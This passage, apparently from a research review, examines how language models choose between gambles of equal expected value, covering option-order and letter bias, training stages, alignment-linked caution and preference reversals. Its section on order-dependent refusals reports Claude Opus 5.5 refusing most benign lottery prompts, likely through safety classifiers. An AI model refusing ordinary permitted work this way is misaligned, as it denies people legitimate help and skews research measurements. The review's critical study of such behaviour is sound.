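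The autonomy story changed Claude Opus 5's choices the most. One governance framework lets the model make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review, and the other allows either 80 or 10, with an average of 45. In a printed answer, Claude Opus 5 chose a fixed 14 over the gamble. It calculated the average of 45 but denied that more autonomy was better, writing "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." When offered a fixed 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared it with 45 and took the gamble.

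Claude Opus 5's answer is poor evidence of risk aversion. A chooser who doesn't want more autonomy loses nothing by settling for 14, just as a coach who is 15 points behind loses nothing by ignoring half a point. The model's switch point in this story seems to be close to 10, the worse of the gamble's two outcomes. A preference for human oversight might produce a switch point that low, but ordinary risk aversion is unlikely to.

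### What the models write about their choices

The two judge models that classified the written answers also examined the answers in which a model chose the higher expected value. In all seven families, the newer model was more likely than the older one to make this choice without discussing the circumstances in the story. The share of such answers rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of the choices with the lower expected value in every model family except GLM, where it reached 11%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 more often followed the story when the expected values favored the other option, doing so in a larger share of their answers than any of their successors.

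It is harder to determine whether the newer models consider the story and dismiss it or never consider it. The judges agreed well on whether an answer engaged with the story, but not on whether an answer that engaged with it then deliberately set it aside. Mikaelson and colleagues report no result for the second question.

Two of Claude Opus 5's answers about the pension fund show that a model can calculate at length and still be inconsistent. In both, the safe fund returns 5%, and the model calculates that the risky fund leaves more money on average after ten years, $2.16 per dollar against $1.63. It also warns both times that a bad decade would force teachers and taxpayers to pay more. It then chooses the safe fund in one answer, reasoning that a strongly risk-averse investor would prefer it, and the risky fund in the other, reasoning that even an investor twice as risk-averse would prefer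 the risky fund.

Both claims use the same standard formula for risk aversion. The first is correct if the formula applies to the money at the end of the decade, and the second if it applies to one year's growth. In the story, a single draw fixes the return for all ten years, so it is better to apply the formula to the money at the end. But the prompt doesn't specify this formula or how cautious the fund should be, so the model has to decide both in each run.

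These results concern choices in which one option has the higher expected value. When the expected values are equal, the story has no numerical advantage to overcome, so it could decide the choice even for a model that otherwise ignores it. This happened with o3 in Payne's crises, where the model calculated that the options were tied and then chose on political grounds. A model that never takes the story into account would have to break the tie some other way. Counting the answers at the tied amount in each vignette would show whether newer models take the sure option there too.

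### Refusals that depend on the order

Claude Opus 5.5 refused most of the questions about tokens for itself or for a human. It also refused 70% of the prompts in the vignettes about AI systems and 33% in those about human affairs. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the prompts that described the gamble first and 1% of those that described the sure option first. The order doesn't change the decision, so Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the wording triggered the refusals. The model also refused up to a third of the prompts for some bare gambles.

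The model may not have made these decisions. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, recent Claude models include safety classifiers that can decline a request before the model writes anything or stop it partway through. Anthropic distinguishes these refusals, which arrive as a code, from those that a model writes in ordinary text. Mikaelson and colleagues received a code without a reason and attribute it to a safety filter. A prompt blocked this way does not show that the model chose the sure option or refused to gamble.

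One known trigger is a prompt that asks the model to write its reasoning in a marked section, as some of the study's prompts do. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't test whether this mattered. The request could explain some refusals, but probably not the effect of order, unless only one of the two orders included it. It also doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5, which has safety classifiers too, refused nothing.

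Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests in the company's standard evaluations, and that work to reduce the classifiers' false alarms continues. The two findings can both be true, because those evaluations cover usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, not lotteries.

Refusals like these can badly distort a sure share, which counts only valid answers. Suppose a researcher gives a model the autonomy story at the tie 200 times, 100 times in each order, with the refusal rates above. This leaves 99 valid answers with the sure option first and 11 with the gamble first. A model that always picks the first option would then have a sure share of 90% (99 of 110), although the average of its sure shares in the two orders is 50%.

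The researcher can correct this by calculating the sure share for each order and averaging the two. Half of the result then depends on 11 answers, so it is imprecise, but it no longer gives more weight to the order with fewer refusals.

Averaging doesn't help if refusals depend on the answer the model was about to give. For example, suppose a model would choose each option 50 times in 100 runs, and a filter blocks 40 of the gambles but only 10 of the sure choices. That leaves 40 sure choices and 10 gambles, so the sure share is 80% instead of 50%. A classifier that acts before the model has written anything cannot cause this bias within a single prompt, but one that stops the model partway through a written justification can. With 89 of 100 answers missing, even if all 11 valid answers were sure choices, the sure share without refusals could be anything from 11% to 100%.

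## Option order and answer letters in conversational and reasoning models

Most of the current models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested gave the same answers in either order, but this is not true of all language models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and found that swapping the options strongly affected those they call conversational models but hardly affected those they call reasoning models. None of their problems had options of exactly equal expected value. Chen, Domingo and Hayes did use such problems in *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, a student poster from Binghamton University. One of the two older models they tested leaned towards the answer "J" whatever the options were, which could easily have been mistaken for an attitude to risk.

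### Three pairs of options and 324 prompts

Ge and colleagues built all their prompts from three pairs of options:

| Pair | Option A | EV of A | Option B | EV of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | A certain 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Only the second pair contains a sure option. In the first pair, A is worth about 1% more than B. In each of the other two, the better option is worth 14% more. Each pair also has a loss version with the same numbers, in which a gain of 100, for example, becomes a loss of 100. This reverses the ranking, so in the second pair a chooser who follows expected value gambles on winning 5,000 rather than take a sure 3,500, but accepts a sure loss of 3,500 rather than risk losing 5,000.

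The second pair can reveal a real dislike of risk, because taking the certain 3,500 gives up 500 on average. The square-root chooser would take the 3,500. A model that takes the gamble may still be slightly risk-averse, but its certainty equivalent must be above 3,500, which is less than 12.5% below the gamble's expected value of 4,000.

Ge and colleagues showed each pair in two orders and in both the gain and the loss version. They also used three instructions, which asked for only the letter A or B, the letter plus a brief sentence of explanation, or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. These combinations made 36 prompts. Another 288 prompts replaced the probabilities with histories, lists of 20 or 100 simulated payoffs from each option. Each model answered every prompt 10 times.

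The histories don't preserve the near-tie in expected value, because random draws from these gambles vary too much. In the first pair, the expected values differ by only 0.36, but the averages of two 20-payoff histories typically differ by about 12. With 100 payoffs, the typical difference is still about 5. So only 12 of the 324 prompts present a near-tie.

### How much the order mattered

Ge and colleagues compared the models by correlating their choice rates across prompts. Among the frontier models, correlations within each group were above 0.8, while those between the groups were typically around 0.6 or lower. These are the members of the two groups:

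| | Reasoning models | Conversational models |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Open models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Olmo-3-32B-Think | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |

The other six of the 20 are versions of the Olmo models from earlier stages of their training.

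To measure the effect of order, Ge and colleagues calculate

order consistency = 1 − average of |p₁ − p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which a model chooses the same option in the two orders. A model that takes an option 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second scores 0.8. One that always takes the first option scores 0. They describe the reasoning models as nearly order-invariant and the conversational models as strongly influenced by order.

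The correlations with expected value give a rough idea of how large the order effect could be. The frontier reasoning models' choice rates correlate at 0.86 to 1 with the choices of a chooser who always takes the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 rules out an order effect, and one of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. For the frontier conversational models, the correlation is below 0.5, so expected value explains less than a quarter of the variation in their choices. Order can explain only part of the rest, because the gain and loss versions, the instructions and the histories also affected these models.

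The score treats chance differences as order effects, which matters with only 10 runs per prompt. A model that picks at random, with no position effect, would score about 0.82 on average. This flaw penalises less decisive models, but it probably explains little of the gap between the groups, since Ge and colleagues found that all the models were fairly decisive.

The score also cannot separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter, because the prompt always lists Option A before Option B. The order effect that Ge and colleagues describe could therefore be a preference for the letter A.

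### One habit that lowers two scores

According to Ge and colleagues, conversational models are also much more sensitive than reasoning models to whether a problem is about gains or losses. Some of this may be the same order effect counted again. Their measure of frame consistency is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the rate at which the model chooses a particular option. A model gets a perfect score if its choices reverse when gains become losses, as those of an expected-value chooser do.

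Suppose a model always takes the first option. When A comes first, the model takes it for both gains and losses, so p(gain) is 1 and 1 − p(loss) is 0. When B comes first, the two values are 0 and 1. The difference is 1 either way, so the model scores 0 for frame consistency, although it pays no attention to whether the numbers are gains or losses. (This assumes that the average treats each order separately, as the definitions suggest.)

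A model that always takes the sure option also scores badly. In the second pair, it scores 0, while a model that takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss scores 1. Prospect theory predicts this second pattern in people, and it would ordinarily count as a framing effect rather than the absence of one.

This helps to explain a result that Ge and colleagues call surprising. They gave the same pairs to 360 US adults, who answered six questions each, and found their choices far less sensitive to order and framing than those of the conversational models. But the human rates are averages across people, so if some favour the first option and others the second, their habits cancel out. Evenly split choices also raise the score, because rates close to 50% can't differ much from each other. Ge and colleagues found the human answers less decisive than those of the models, and close to random for losses.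 The comparison therefore doesn't show that an individual person is as little affected by order as GPT-5.1.

### Mathematical training or a chance to calculate

Three of the open models come in both a conversational and a reasoning version, which makes it easier to see what separates the groups. Ge and colleagues fitted a prospect-theory formula to the answers of each version. One of its parameters, β, measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value, much like μ in Marks and Vollberg's formulas. It can range from 0.01, where choices are practically random, to 1,000. These are the values for the prompts that state the probabilities:

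| Model | β for gains, conversational | β for gains, reasoning | β for losses, conversational | β for losses, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 726 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 1,000 | 121 | 1,000 |

The reasoning version responds much more sharply in every row. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

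The two β values of 0.01 need some caution, as does the same value for GPT-4.1, which Ge and colleagues describe as essentially random for losses. The formula has no term for option order, so it must predict the same rate for both orders. If a model always takes the first option, the formula's best fit is 50% everywhere, which gives a β near zero, just as random choice does.

Larger open models generally followed expected value more closely than smaller ones. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking followed it more closely than the frontier model Gemini 2.5 Flash, so training can matter more than size.

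The Olmo versions from earlier training stages complicate the explanation. The reasoning version already had a β of 1,000 for gains after its first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, and later stages changed little. But the conversational version started from this first-stage reasoning version and lost much of its sharpness during further training on other examples. Mathematical training cannot be enough by itself if later training can undo its effect on these choices.

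Another possibility is that reasoning models do better because they calculate before they answer. The instructions given to the conversational models do not test this well. Asking for a brief sentence of explanation moved most of them closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back again. That instruction asks for the letter "plus a brief mathematical explanation", so a model may well write the letter first and then justify it, when the calculation can no longer improve the answer. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate answers given before the explanation from answers given after it. Mikaelson and colleagues asked for the reasoning first, and the older OpenAI models they tested moved closer to risk neutrality.

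One could test this by giving a conversational model the 36 prompts again, with an instruction to work out both expected values before naming a letter. If the order effect disappeared, that would mean the model could already do this calculation but had lacked the opportunity to do it before answering.

The fitted risk parameters are less useful than β. For GPT-5.1, the estimated exponent of the value function is 0.87, which suggests mild risk aversion for gains, but its 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate and would mean risk-seeking. Six problems are probably too few to determine the exponent. With suitable probability weights, exponents of 0.87 and 1.33 both predict choosing the option with the higher expected value in all six. GPT-5.1's answers show that it follows expected value here, but the exponent is not reliable evidence of its attitude to risk.

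### From a 1% difference to none

The reasoning models' indifference to order does not necessarily extend to exact ties. A model that calculates the expected values of the first pair gets 33 and 32.64, a small difference but enough to determine the choice in either order. A model that follows expected value and breaks ties by taking the first option would score a perfect 1 on all 36 prompts that state probabilities. But if the second option paid 33 with certainty, that model's answer would depend entirely on order.

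The three steady models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests broke ties the same way whichever option came first, but o3 was not one of them. These results therefore don't show whether o3 chose the certain option in Payne's symbolic problem because it came first.

For conversational models, the results carry over more easily, though not with certainty. If position affects a choice even when one option is worth 14% more, it should have at least as much influence when both options are worth the same. But the order score averages over all the pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the near-tie. A model may also have a habit at exact ties, such as taking the certain option, that overrides position. The three pairs include only one certain option, and never at equal expected value, so they can't reveal such a habit.

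### A lean towards the letter J

The Binghamton poster tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, but its design can detect something that most later studies can't. Chen and colleagues wrote 380 problems, each pairing a sure amount between −10 and +10 dollars with a gamble of equal expected value. The gamble's probability ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 points. For example, one problem paired a sure loss of 10 dollars with a 10% chance of losing 100. They tested each problem 50 times.

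Two of the three prompt templates state the payoffs and probabilities, one in the style of "−$10 with certainty" and the other in the style of "A sure loss $10". The third describes two buckets of 20 tickets each, lists the value of every ticket, and asks the model to choose a bucket to draw from. All three label the options F and J instead of A and B. The letter assigned to each option and the order of the options were randomized.

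GPT-3.5-turbo leaned towards J under all three templates, regardless of the content. To see what this would have done to a simpler experiment, suppose that a model answers J in 70% of runs and ignores everything else in the prompt (the 70% is only for illustration, since the poster describes the bias without giving a rate). These are the results under three ways of assigning the letters, in percentages:

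| Letters | Sure share | Share of J answers |
|---|---|---|
| The sure option is always J | 70 | 70 |
| The sure option is always F | 30 | 70 |
| Chance decides | 50 | 70 |

A researcher would report clear risk aversion with the first labelling and clear risk-seeking with the second. Only assigning the letters at random would show that the model chooses by letter and has no preference between the options.

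The examples printed on the poster all happen to label the gamble F and the sure loss J. If Chen and colleagues had kept those letters throughout, GPT-3.5-turbo would have seemed to favour the sure option in all three templates, whatever its real preference. The result would have looked convincing because it would have held under rewording, as the templates change everything except the letters. The sample would also have been large. With 380 problems and 50 runs each, there would be 19,000 answers per template, enough to reduce the margin of error on a 70% share to less than 1 point.

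Assigning letters at random reduces the effect of letter bias on the overall average more reliably than on the result for any single problem. If the letters are drawn anew for each run, the sure option will usually be J in 18 to 32 of the 50 runs. A model that always answers J would then have a sure share of 36% to 64% on a given problem, by chance alone. Giving each option each letter in exactly 25 runs would avoid this without requiring more runs.

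GPT-4o showed little bias towards either letter. It was highly risk-averse for gains under two of the three templates, and it gambled more often when the problem was about losses. Since the letters and the order were randomized, neither can explain that preference for sure gains. The wording of the templates could still explain it, because the preference did not appear under the third.

A tie-breaking rule such as "take the option with the lower variance" does not fit GPT-4o's answers well either, because it would favour the sure option as much for losses as for gains. A rule that depends on whether the amounts are gains or losses would fit, and so would the curved value function of prospect theory. All 380 problems are ties, so the poster can't show whether GPT-4o would have given up any money for certainty.

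In the poster's tests, GPT-4o preferred sure gains even when the options were in random order, so position is a less likely explanation of its forced choices in Payne's symbolic problem.

This evidence should carry limited weight because the poster belongs to the student sessions listed in Binghamton University's *2025 Research Days* (2025) and presents its choice rates as coloured grids with a few sentences of interpretation. The design is worth repeating with current models and published tables, especially because it varies letter and position independently. Doing the same in the prompts of Ge and colleagues would show whether conversational models favour the first option or the letter A.

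## Base, instruction-tuned and aligned models on generated equal-value pairs

Most of the models discussed so far were fully trained, so their answers can't show when in training a preference for the safer option appears. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests and answers, and alignment training favours answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless, though in practice these two stages overlap. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models from different stages on pairs of lotteries with equal expected value. They don't report how often any model chose the safer lottery, and the utility functions they fitted are not a substitute for that rate. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, provide more direct evidence that alignment training causes caution, but their tasks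 don't hold expected value fixed.

### How the generator builds a pair

Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 questions with equal expected values. Each question starts with a random EV between $100 and $1,000, and the program then builds two lotteries around it, each in three steps:

1. Draw the probability p of the higher payoff, between 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Draw the lower payoff L, between 0 and 80% of the EV.
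3. Set the higher payoff to H = (EV − (1 − p) × L) / p, which gives the lottery the required mean.

Suppose the EV is $500. If the first lottery gets p = 0.5 and L = 300, its higher payoff is $700. If the second gets p = 0.25 and L = 100, its higher payoff is (500 − 75) / 0.25, or $1,700. The model then has to choose between a 50% chance of $700 (otherwise $300) and a 25% chance of $1,700 (otherwise $100). The standard deviations are $200 and about $693, so the first lottery counts as safe and the second as risky. The model is asked only which option it prefers, and neither is labelled safe in the prompt.

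The safe option is never a guaranteed amount. A lottery's standard deviation is (EV − L) × √((1 − p) / p), which lies between 10% and 200% of the EV. With an EV of $500, the safest lottery the program can produce pays about $525 with a probability of 80% and $400 otherwise. The dataset therefore can't show how often a model chooses a sure payoff. A rule such as "take the guaranteed amount" never applies, although one such as "take the lower variance" still does.

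The tie is also harder to detect than in the sure-payoff studies. The token gamble only requires halving 20, but here a model has to multiply four payoffs by their probabilities and add the results in pairs. All the models were limited to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which leaves little room for this arithmetic. A model that hasn't detected the tie may choose the option with the largest prize or avoid the one with the smallest, so its choice doesn't show how it breaks ties.

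Ranking the lotteries by variance is again a problem because, as Rothschild and Stiglitz showed, a risk-averse chooser can prefer the lottery with the larger variance. With an EV of $500, the program could also pair an even chance of $900 or $100 with a 20% chance of $1,500 and otherwise $250. The second lottery has the larger variance, but the square-root chooser prefers it (20.4 against 20.0 in expected utility) because its worst payoff is $250 rather than $100. If the program draws the two lotteries independently around their shared mean, about a third of the pairs are of this kind, and in those pairs the "risky" option may well be the cautious choice.

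### Six small models and the missing counts

Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two are base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two are their instruction-tuned versions. The other two are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from a larger model's answers.

The paper's summary contrasts pre-trained, instruction-tuned and "RLHF-aligned" models, the last meaning models aligned through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The third group is hard to identify among the models tested. The appendix describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as trained to align with human preferences, which puts it in both the second and third groups. The sample therefore allows a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, but it can't isolate the effect of alignment training.

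The prompts also differed. The instruction-tuned models received an ordinary chat message, while the distilled DeepSeek model's prompt included two sample questions with the answers B and A. Any difference between these models could come partly from the prompt.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether they counterbalanced the order of the options. If the program prints the two lotteries in the order it draws them, the riskier one comes first about half the time. A model that always answers A would then appear to choose at random, as it would in the fits of Ge and colleagues.

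The results in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) suggest that this is a serious possibility. Twelve models were offered a choice between two identical portfolios, labelled A and B, and nine of them gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also in the sample of Wang and colleagues, had the most even average split, at about 58 to 42.

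### What the fitted utility functions show

In place of counts, Wang and colleagues report how well utility functions predict the choices. They fitted several kinds of function to each model's answers and measured the share of new answers that each one predicted correctly. They also did this for a second set of 10,000 questions, in which the two lotteries generally have different EVs. These are the results for the best function in each case (in percentages):

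| Model | Stage or speciality | Equal EVs | Different EVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 83.0 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 68.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 68.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 72.4 | 73.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models behave more like utility maximisers than base and reasoning models do. They suggest that the poorly fitted models follow a more complicated decision rule, but a simple habit of answering A would also produce a poor fit. The 50-token limit is also too short for the distilled DeepSeek model, which normally reasons at length.

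A better fit means only that a model's choices are more regular, not that the model is more cautious. A model that always took the riskier lottery would be just as regular as one that never did.

The Qwen comparison is probably unusable. The base and instruction-tuned models have the same accuracy to two decimals for four of the seven functions on the equal-EV questions, and for six of the seven on the other questions. Two different models would hardly ever match this often, so some of the numbers look like copying errors.

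The Llama result has a different problem, which is that two of its accuracy scores are incompatible. Two of the fitted functions, CARA and Epstein–Zin, can only represent risk aversion or neutrality in this setup, so both must predict the safer lottery in the roughly two-thirds of pairs where every risk-averse chooser would take it. They can disagree only on the remaining third, so their accuracies shouldn't differ by much more than 33 points. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the equal-EV questions, CARA scored 20.1% and Epstein–Zin 83.0%. The first score implies that the model mostly chose the riskier lottery, and the second that it mostly chose the safer one. At least one score must reflect a fault in the fitting or the table, and until someone publishes the raw choices, it is unclear which kind of lottery the model prefers.

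One other result does suggest that instruction tuning is associated with more caution. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a 13-question risk-tolerance test from personal finance, where a lower score means more caution. Under neutral instructions, the average score fell from 27.8 for the Llama base model to 25.6 for its instruction-tuned version, and from 26.9 to 22.7 for Qwen. However, the test doesn't keep the options' expected values equal. One question offers $1,000 in cash or a 50% chance of $5,000, so taking the cash gives up $1,500 on average.

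### Why ties reveal direction better than strength

A chooser with the utility function √x and one with a far more concave function both take the $700-or-$300 lottery over the $1,700-or-$100 one. Their answers are the same, so a researcher who sees only such answers learns that both dislike risk but not how much. (The third of the pairs in which cautious choosers disagree does contain some information about strength.)

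One might hope to learn more from how consistently a model chooses the safer lottery. But a model may choose it only 60% of the time because its dislike of risk is weak, or because its answers are noisy. The formula that Buchanan and Foster use makes the difficulty explicit. Their models choose between portfolios with a stated expected return m and standard deviation s, both in percent, and the value of a portfolio is

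V = m − β(s² + m²),

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is κ(V_A − V_B), where κ measures how sharply the model responds to differences in value. When the expected returns are equal, this reduces to −κβ(s_A² − s_B²). Only the product of κ and β matters then, and no number of ties can separate the two.

Their estimates for two models show how misleading the product can be. Google's Gemma 4 has a κ of 1.48 and a β of 0.004, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a κ of 0.039 and a β of 0.009. If both choose between two portfolios with an expected return of 10%, one with a standard deviation of 10% and the other of 20%, the formula implies that Gemma takes the safer one about 86% of the time and Llama about 53%. If the expected return on the riskier portfolio rises, Gemma becomes indifferent at about 11.3% and Llama at about 13.4%. Llama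 therefore requires a larger premium for risk, but it chooses the safer portfolio less often when expected returns are equal because it responds weakly to all differences in value.

Buchanan and Foster could estimate β separately because their questions vary the expected return as well as the risk. Sweetening works for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found that all six models were easier to fit when the EVs differed, and they consider those questions more informative. Their inference is right, but the better fit alone doesn't establish it, because a function can predict many of these choices just by picking the option with the higher EV.

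### Whether alignment training causes caution

Ouyang and colleagues first compared 50 models and found that those with higher safety or ethics ratings tended to make more cautious choices. The models also differed in size, age and training text, so the correlation could have many causes. The researchers therefore further trained five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral) on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and repeated the risk tasks. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% decrease in its appetite for risk. If those are relative changes, a model that had invested $5 would invest between $4.60 and $4.90 after such an increase.

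Two of the tasks state their payoffs, and in both the expected payoff depends on the choice. In the first, the model has $10 and decides how much of it to bet. It loses its stake with a probability of 67%, and otherwise wins 2.5 times as much. If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar bet has an expected gain of 15.5 cents (0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67). A risk-neutral model then bets all $10, and one that bets nothing gives up an expected $1.55. But the wording could also mean that the 2.5 times includes the returned stake. In that case, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and betting nothing has the highest expected payoff. A model could therefore seem more cautious after further training because it reads the wording differently.

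The second task is a menu of six options, each with two equally likely payoffs:

| Option | Payoffs | EV |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 or 28 | 28 |
| B | 24 or 36 | 30 |
| C | 20 or 44 | 32 |
| D | 16 or 52 | 34 |
| E | 12 or 60 | 36 |
| F | 2 or 70 | 36 |

Only options E and F have the same expected value. A model that moves from F to E after alignment training loses nothing on average, and a change in how it breaks ties would be enough to explain the move. Tie-breaking can't explain a move from E to A, which gives up 8 in expected value for a certain payoff. A percentage drop in risk appetite could come from either kind of move, so it would help to know how many models ended up at each option.

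The other tasks are a direct question about the model's attitude to risk, a rating of its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and a realistic investment decision. The first two measure how a model describes itself, and training on harmless answers could easily teach it to call itself careful without changing what it picks. The investment results are stronger evidence that the choices change too, since some of the aligned models refused to invest anything. The caution also persisted when the prompt told the models to be risk-loving.

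Because the same models took the tasks before and after the training, this is much better evidence of causation than a comparison between finished models. It is less certain which feature of the training caused the change. Training on any set of polite, measured answers might have a similar effect, and training the same models on ethically neutral examples in the same style would test this. The two GPT models had already gone through alignment training at OpenAI, so their results measure the effect of further alignment training. Alignment is at most one influence among several, since the newer full-size OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were closer to risk-neutral than GPT-4.1.

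In more recent estimates, from June 2026, Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models were risk-averse. They showed every pair of portfolios in both orders to remove the position effect. The estimates of β range from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. To switch from a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 20% to one with a standard deviation of 30%, Qwen3-8B would need a return of about 12% and Ministral 3 about 18%. These models therefore give up expected return for safety, rather than only choosing the safer option when expected returns are equal.

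That result fits the claim that alignment causes caution, but it is a weak test of the claim because all twelve models had been trained further after the base stage. They may have learned caution from the text used in base training, which contains plenty of conventional financial advice. The prompt also invites such advice by asking about an "annual financial portfolio" and stating the standard deviation. GPT-4o mini is clearly risk-averse here, yet in Marks and Vollberg's experiment it took more than half of the gambles whose expected value was lower than the sure amount.

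For the open models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores that a model assigns to the letters A and B instead of having it write an answer. The same method would work on a base model, which often fails to follow instructions but always assigns a score to the next word. They have already measured the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so running the base version on the same portfolios would show whether β is higher after instruction tuning. Adding pairs with equal expected returns would show whether the choices at a tie also change.

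## Equal-value choices in which neither option is certain

In most of the experiments so far, the cautious option was also the certain one. A model's choice of a sure payoff may reflect a preference for certainty, for a smaller spread of outcomes, or for a better chance of winning something. Payne, for example, attributed his models' choices to an aversion to variance, but a preference for certainty would explain them equally well. If both options are gambles, a preference for certainty cannot explain the choice.

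In a preregistered experiment from 2026, four recent models chose between two gambles of equal expected value and also priced each one. The models often chose the gamble that was more likely to win but put a higher price on the other, although tie-breaking and noisy prices could account for much of this. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models on a menu of three gambles that differ in variance. One model took the riskiest gamble in about nine decisions out of ten, and two others hardly ever took it.

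### The likelier win is also the safer one

Consider an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $1,200, with nothing otherwise. Both gambles have an expected value of $240. The likelier gamble has a standard deviation of $120 and the long shot one of $480. (The author of the 2026 experiment illustrates it with two sales leads, an 80% chance of a $300 job and a 20% chance of a $1,400 job, and describes them as equal in expected value. The second lead is actually worth $280 on average. Lowering the larger job to $1,200 makes the pair a tie.)

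A gamble that pays either one prize or nothing has variance m²(1 − p)/p, where m is the expected value and p is the chance of winning. When two such gambles have the same expected value, the one that wins more often therefore has less variance. A model that prefers it could be responding to the higher chance of winning or to the lower variance.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing both

The four models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each saw 28 pairs that set a likely modest payoff against an unlikely large one. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values, while others modestly favoured either the likelier gamble or the less likely one. Another eight pairs were dominance checks, in which one gamble was plainly better, as a 60% chance of $10 is better than a 50% chance of $8.

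For every pair, the model answered three questions in separate prompts, with no memory of its other answers: which gamble it preferred, at what price it would sell the likelier one, and at what price it would sell the less likely one. With 36 pairs, three questions, three prompt formats, two reasoning settings, four models and ten repeats, there were 25,920 calls. The main format states probabilities as decimals, and another states them as fractions. A third describes the choice in terms of ownership, which makes it more like the selling questions. The reasoning settings were the lowest and highest that each provider offered.

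To compare choices with prices, let c be the share of choices that go to the likelier gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which that gamble gets the higher price, with equal prices split evenly. Then

disagreement = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

Suppose a model chooses the likelier gamble over the long shot in 8 of 10 runs but prices it higher in only 35% of comparisons. The rate of disagreement between its choices and prices is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. The first term covers choosing the likelier gamble and pricing the long shot higher, and the second covers choosing the long shot and pricing the likelier gamble higher.

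These are the averages over the four models in the main format (in percentages):

| Result | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the likelier win, prices the long shot higher | 38.9 | 25.4 |
| Chooses the long shot, prices the likelier win higher | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| Total disagreement | 48.4 | 30.7 |

The difference between the first two rows equals the average of c − v. At the lowest reasoning settings, the likelier gamble's win rate was therefore 29.4 percentage points higher in choices than in price comparisons. At the highest settings, the gap was 20.1 points.

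All four models gave inconsistent answers less often at the highest setting. The improvement was largest for Claude Opus 4.7 and smallest for GPT-5.5. Longer answers may have helped, since the average visible answer grew from 47 tokens to 452, but Gemini improved even though its answers got slightly shorter.

The order of the gambles was exactly balanced. No model refused a question outright, and only nine answers were unreadable. Disagreement was low on the dominance checks, so the models could generally tell a better gamble from a worse one.

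### Why a reversal counts against one attitude to risk

A chooser with a single utility function puts the higher price on whichever of two gambles it would choose. The square-root chooser takes an 80% chance of $300 over a 20% chance of $1,200, and its certainty equivalents for them are $192 and $48. A chooser with the utility function u(x) = x² takes the 20% chance of $1,200, which it values at about $537, compared with about $268 for the other gamble.

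People often choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found these preference reversals in the early 1970s, and they also occur when the gambles have equal expected value. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov, 2015) describes an eye-tracking study of such gambles, in which people systematically chose the one with the better chance of winning but asked a higher price for the one with the larger prize. According to Yukalov, people give payoffs more weight when they set a price than when they choose. Setting a price may draw attention to the prizes because a price is also an amount of money, while choosing may draw attention to the chance of winning anything.

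The same explanation could apply to language models. But their training data probably also includes text about preference reversals, and they may reproduce the published answers when they recognise the task. Using less recognisable gambles would help to test this.

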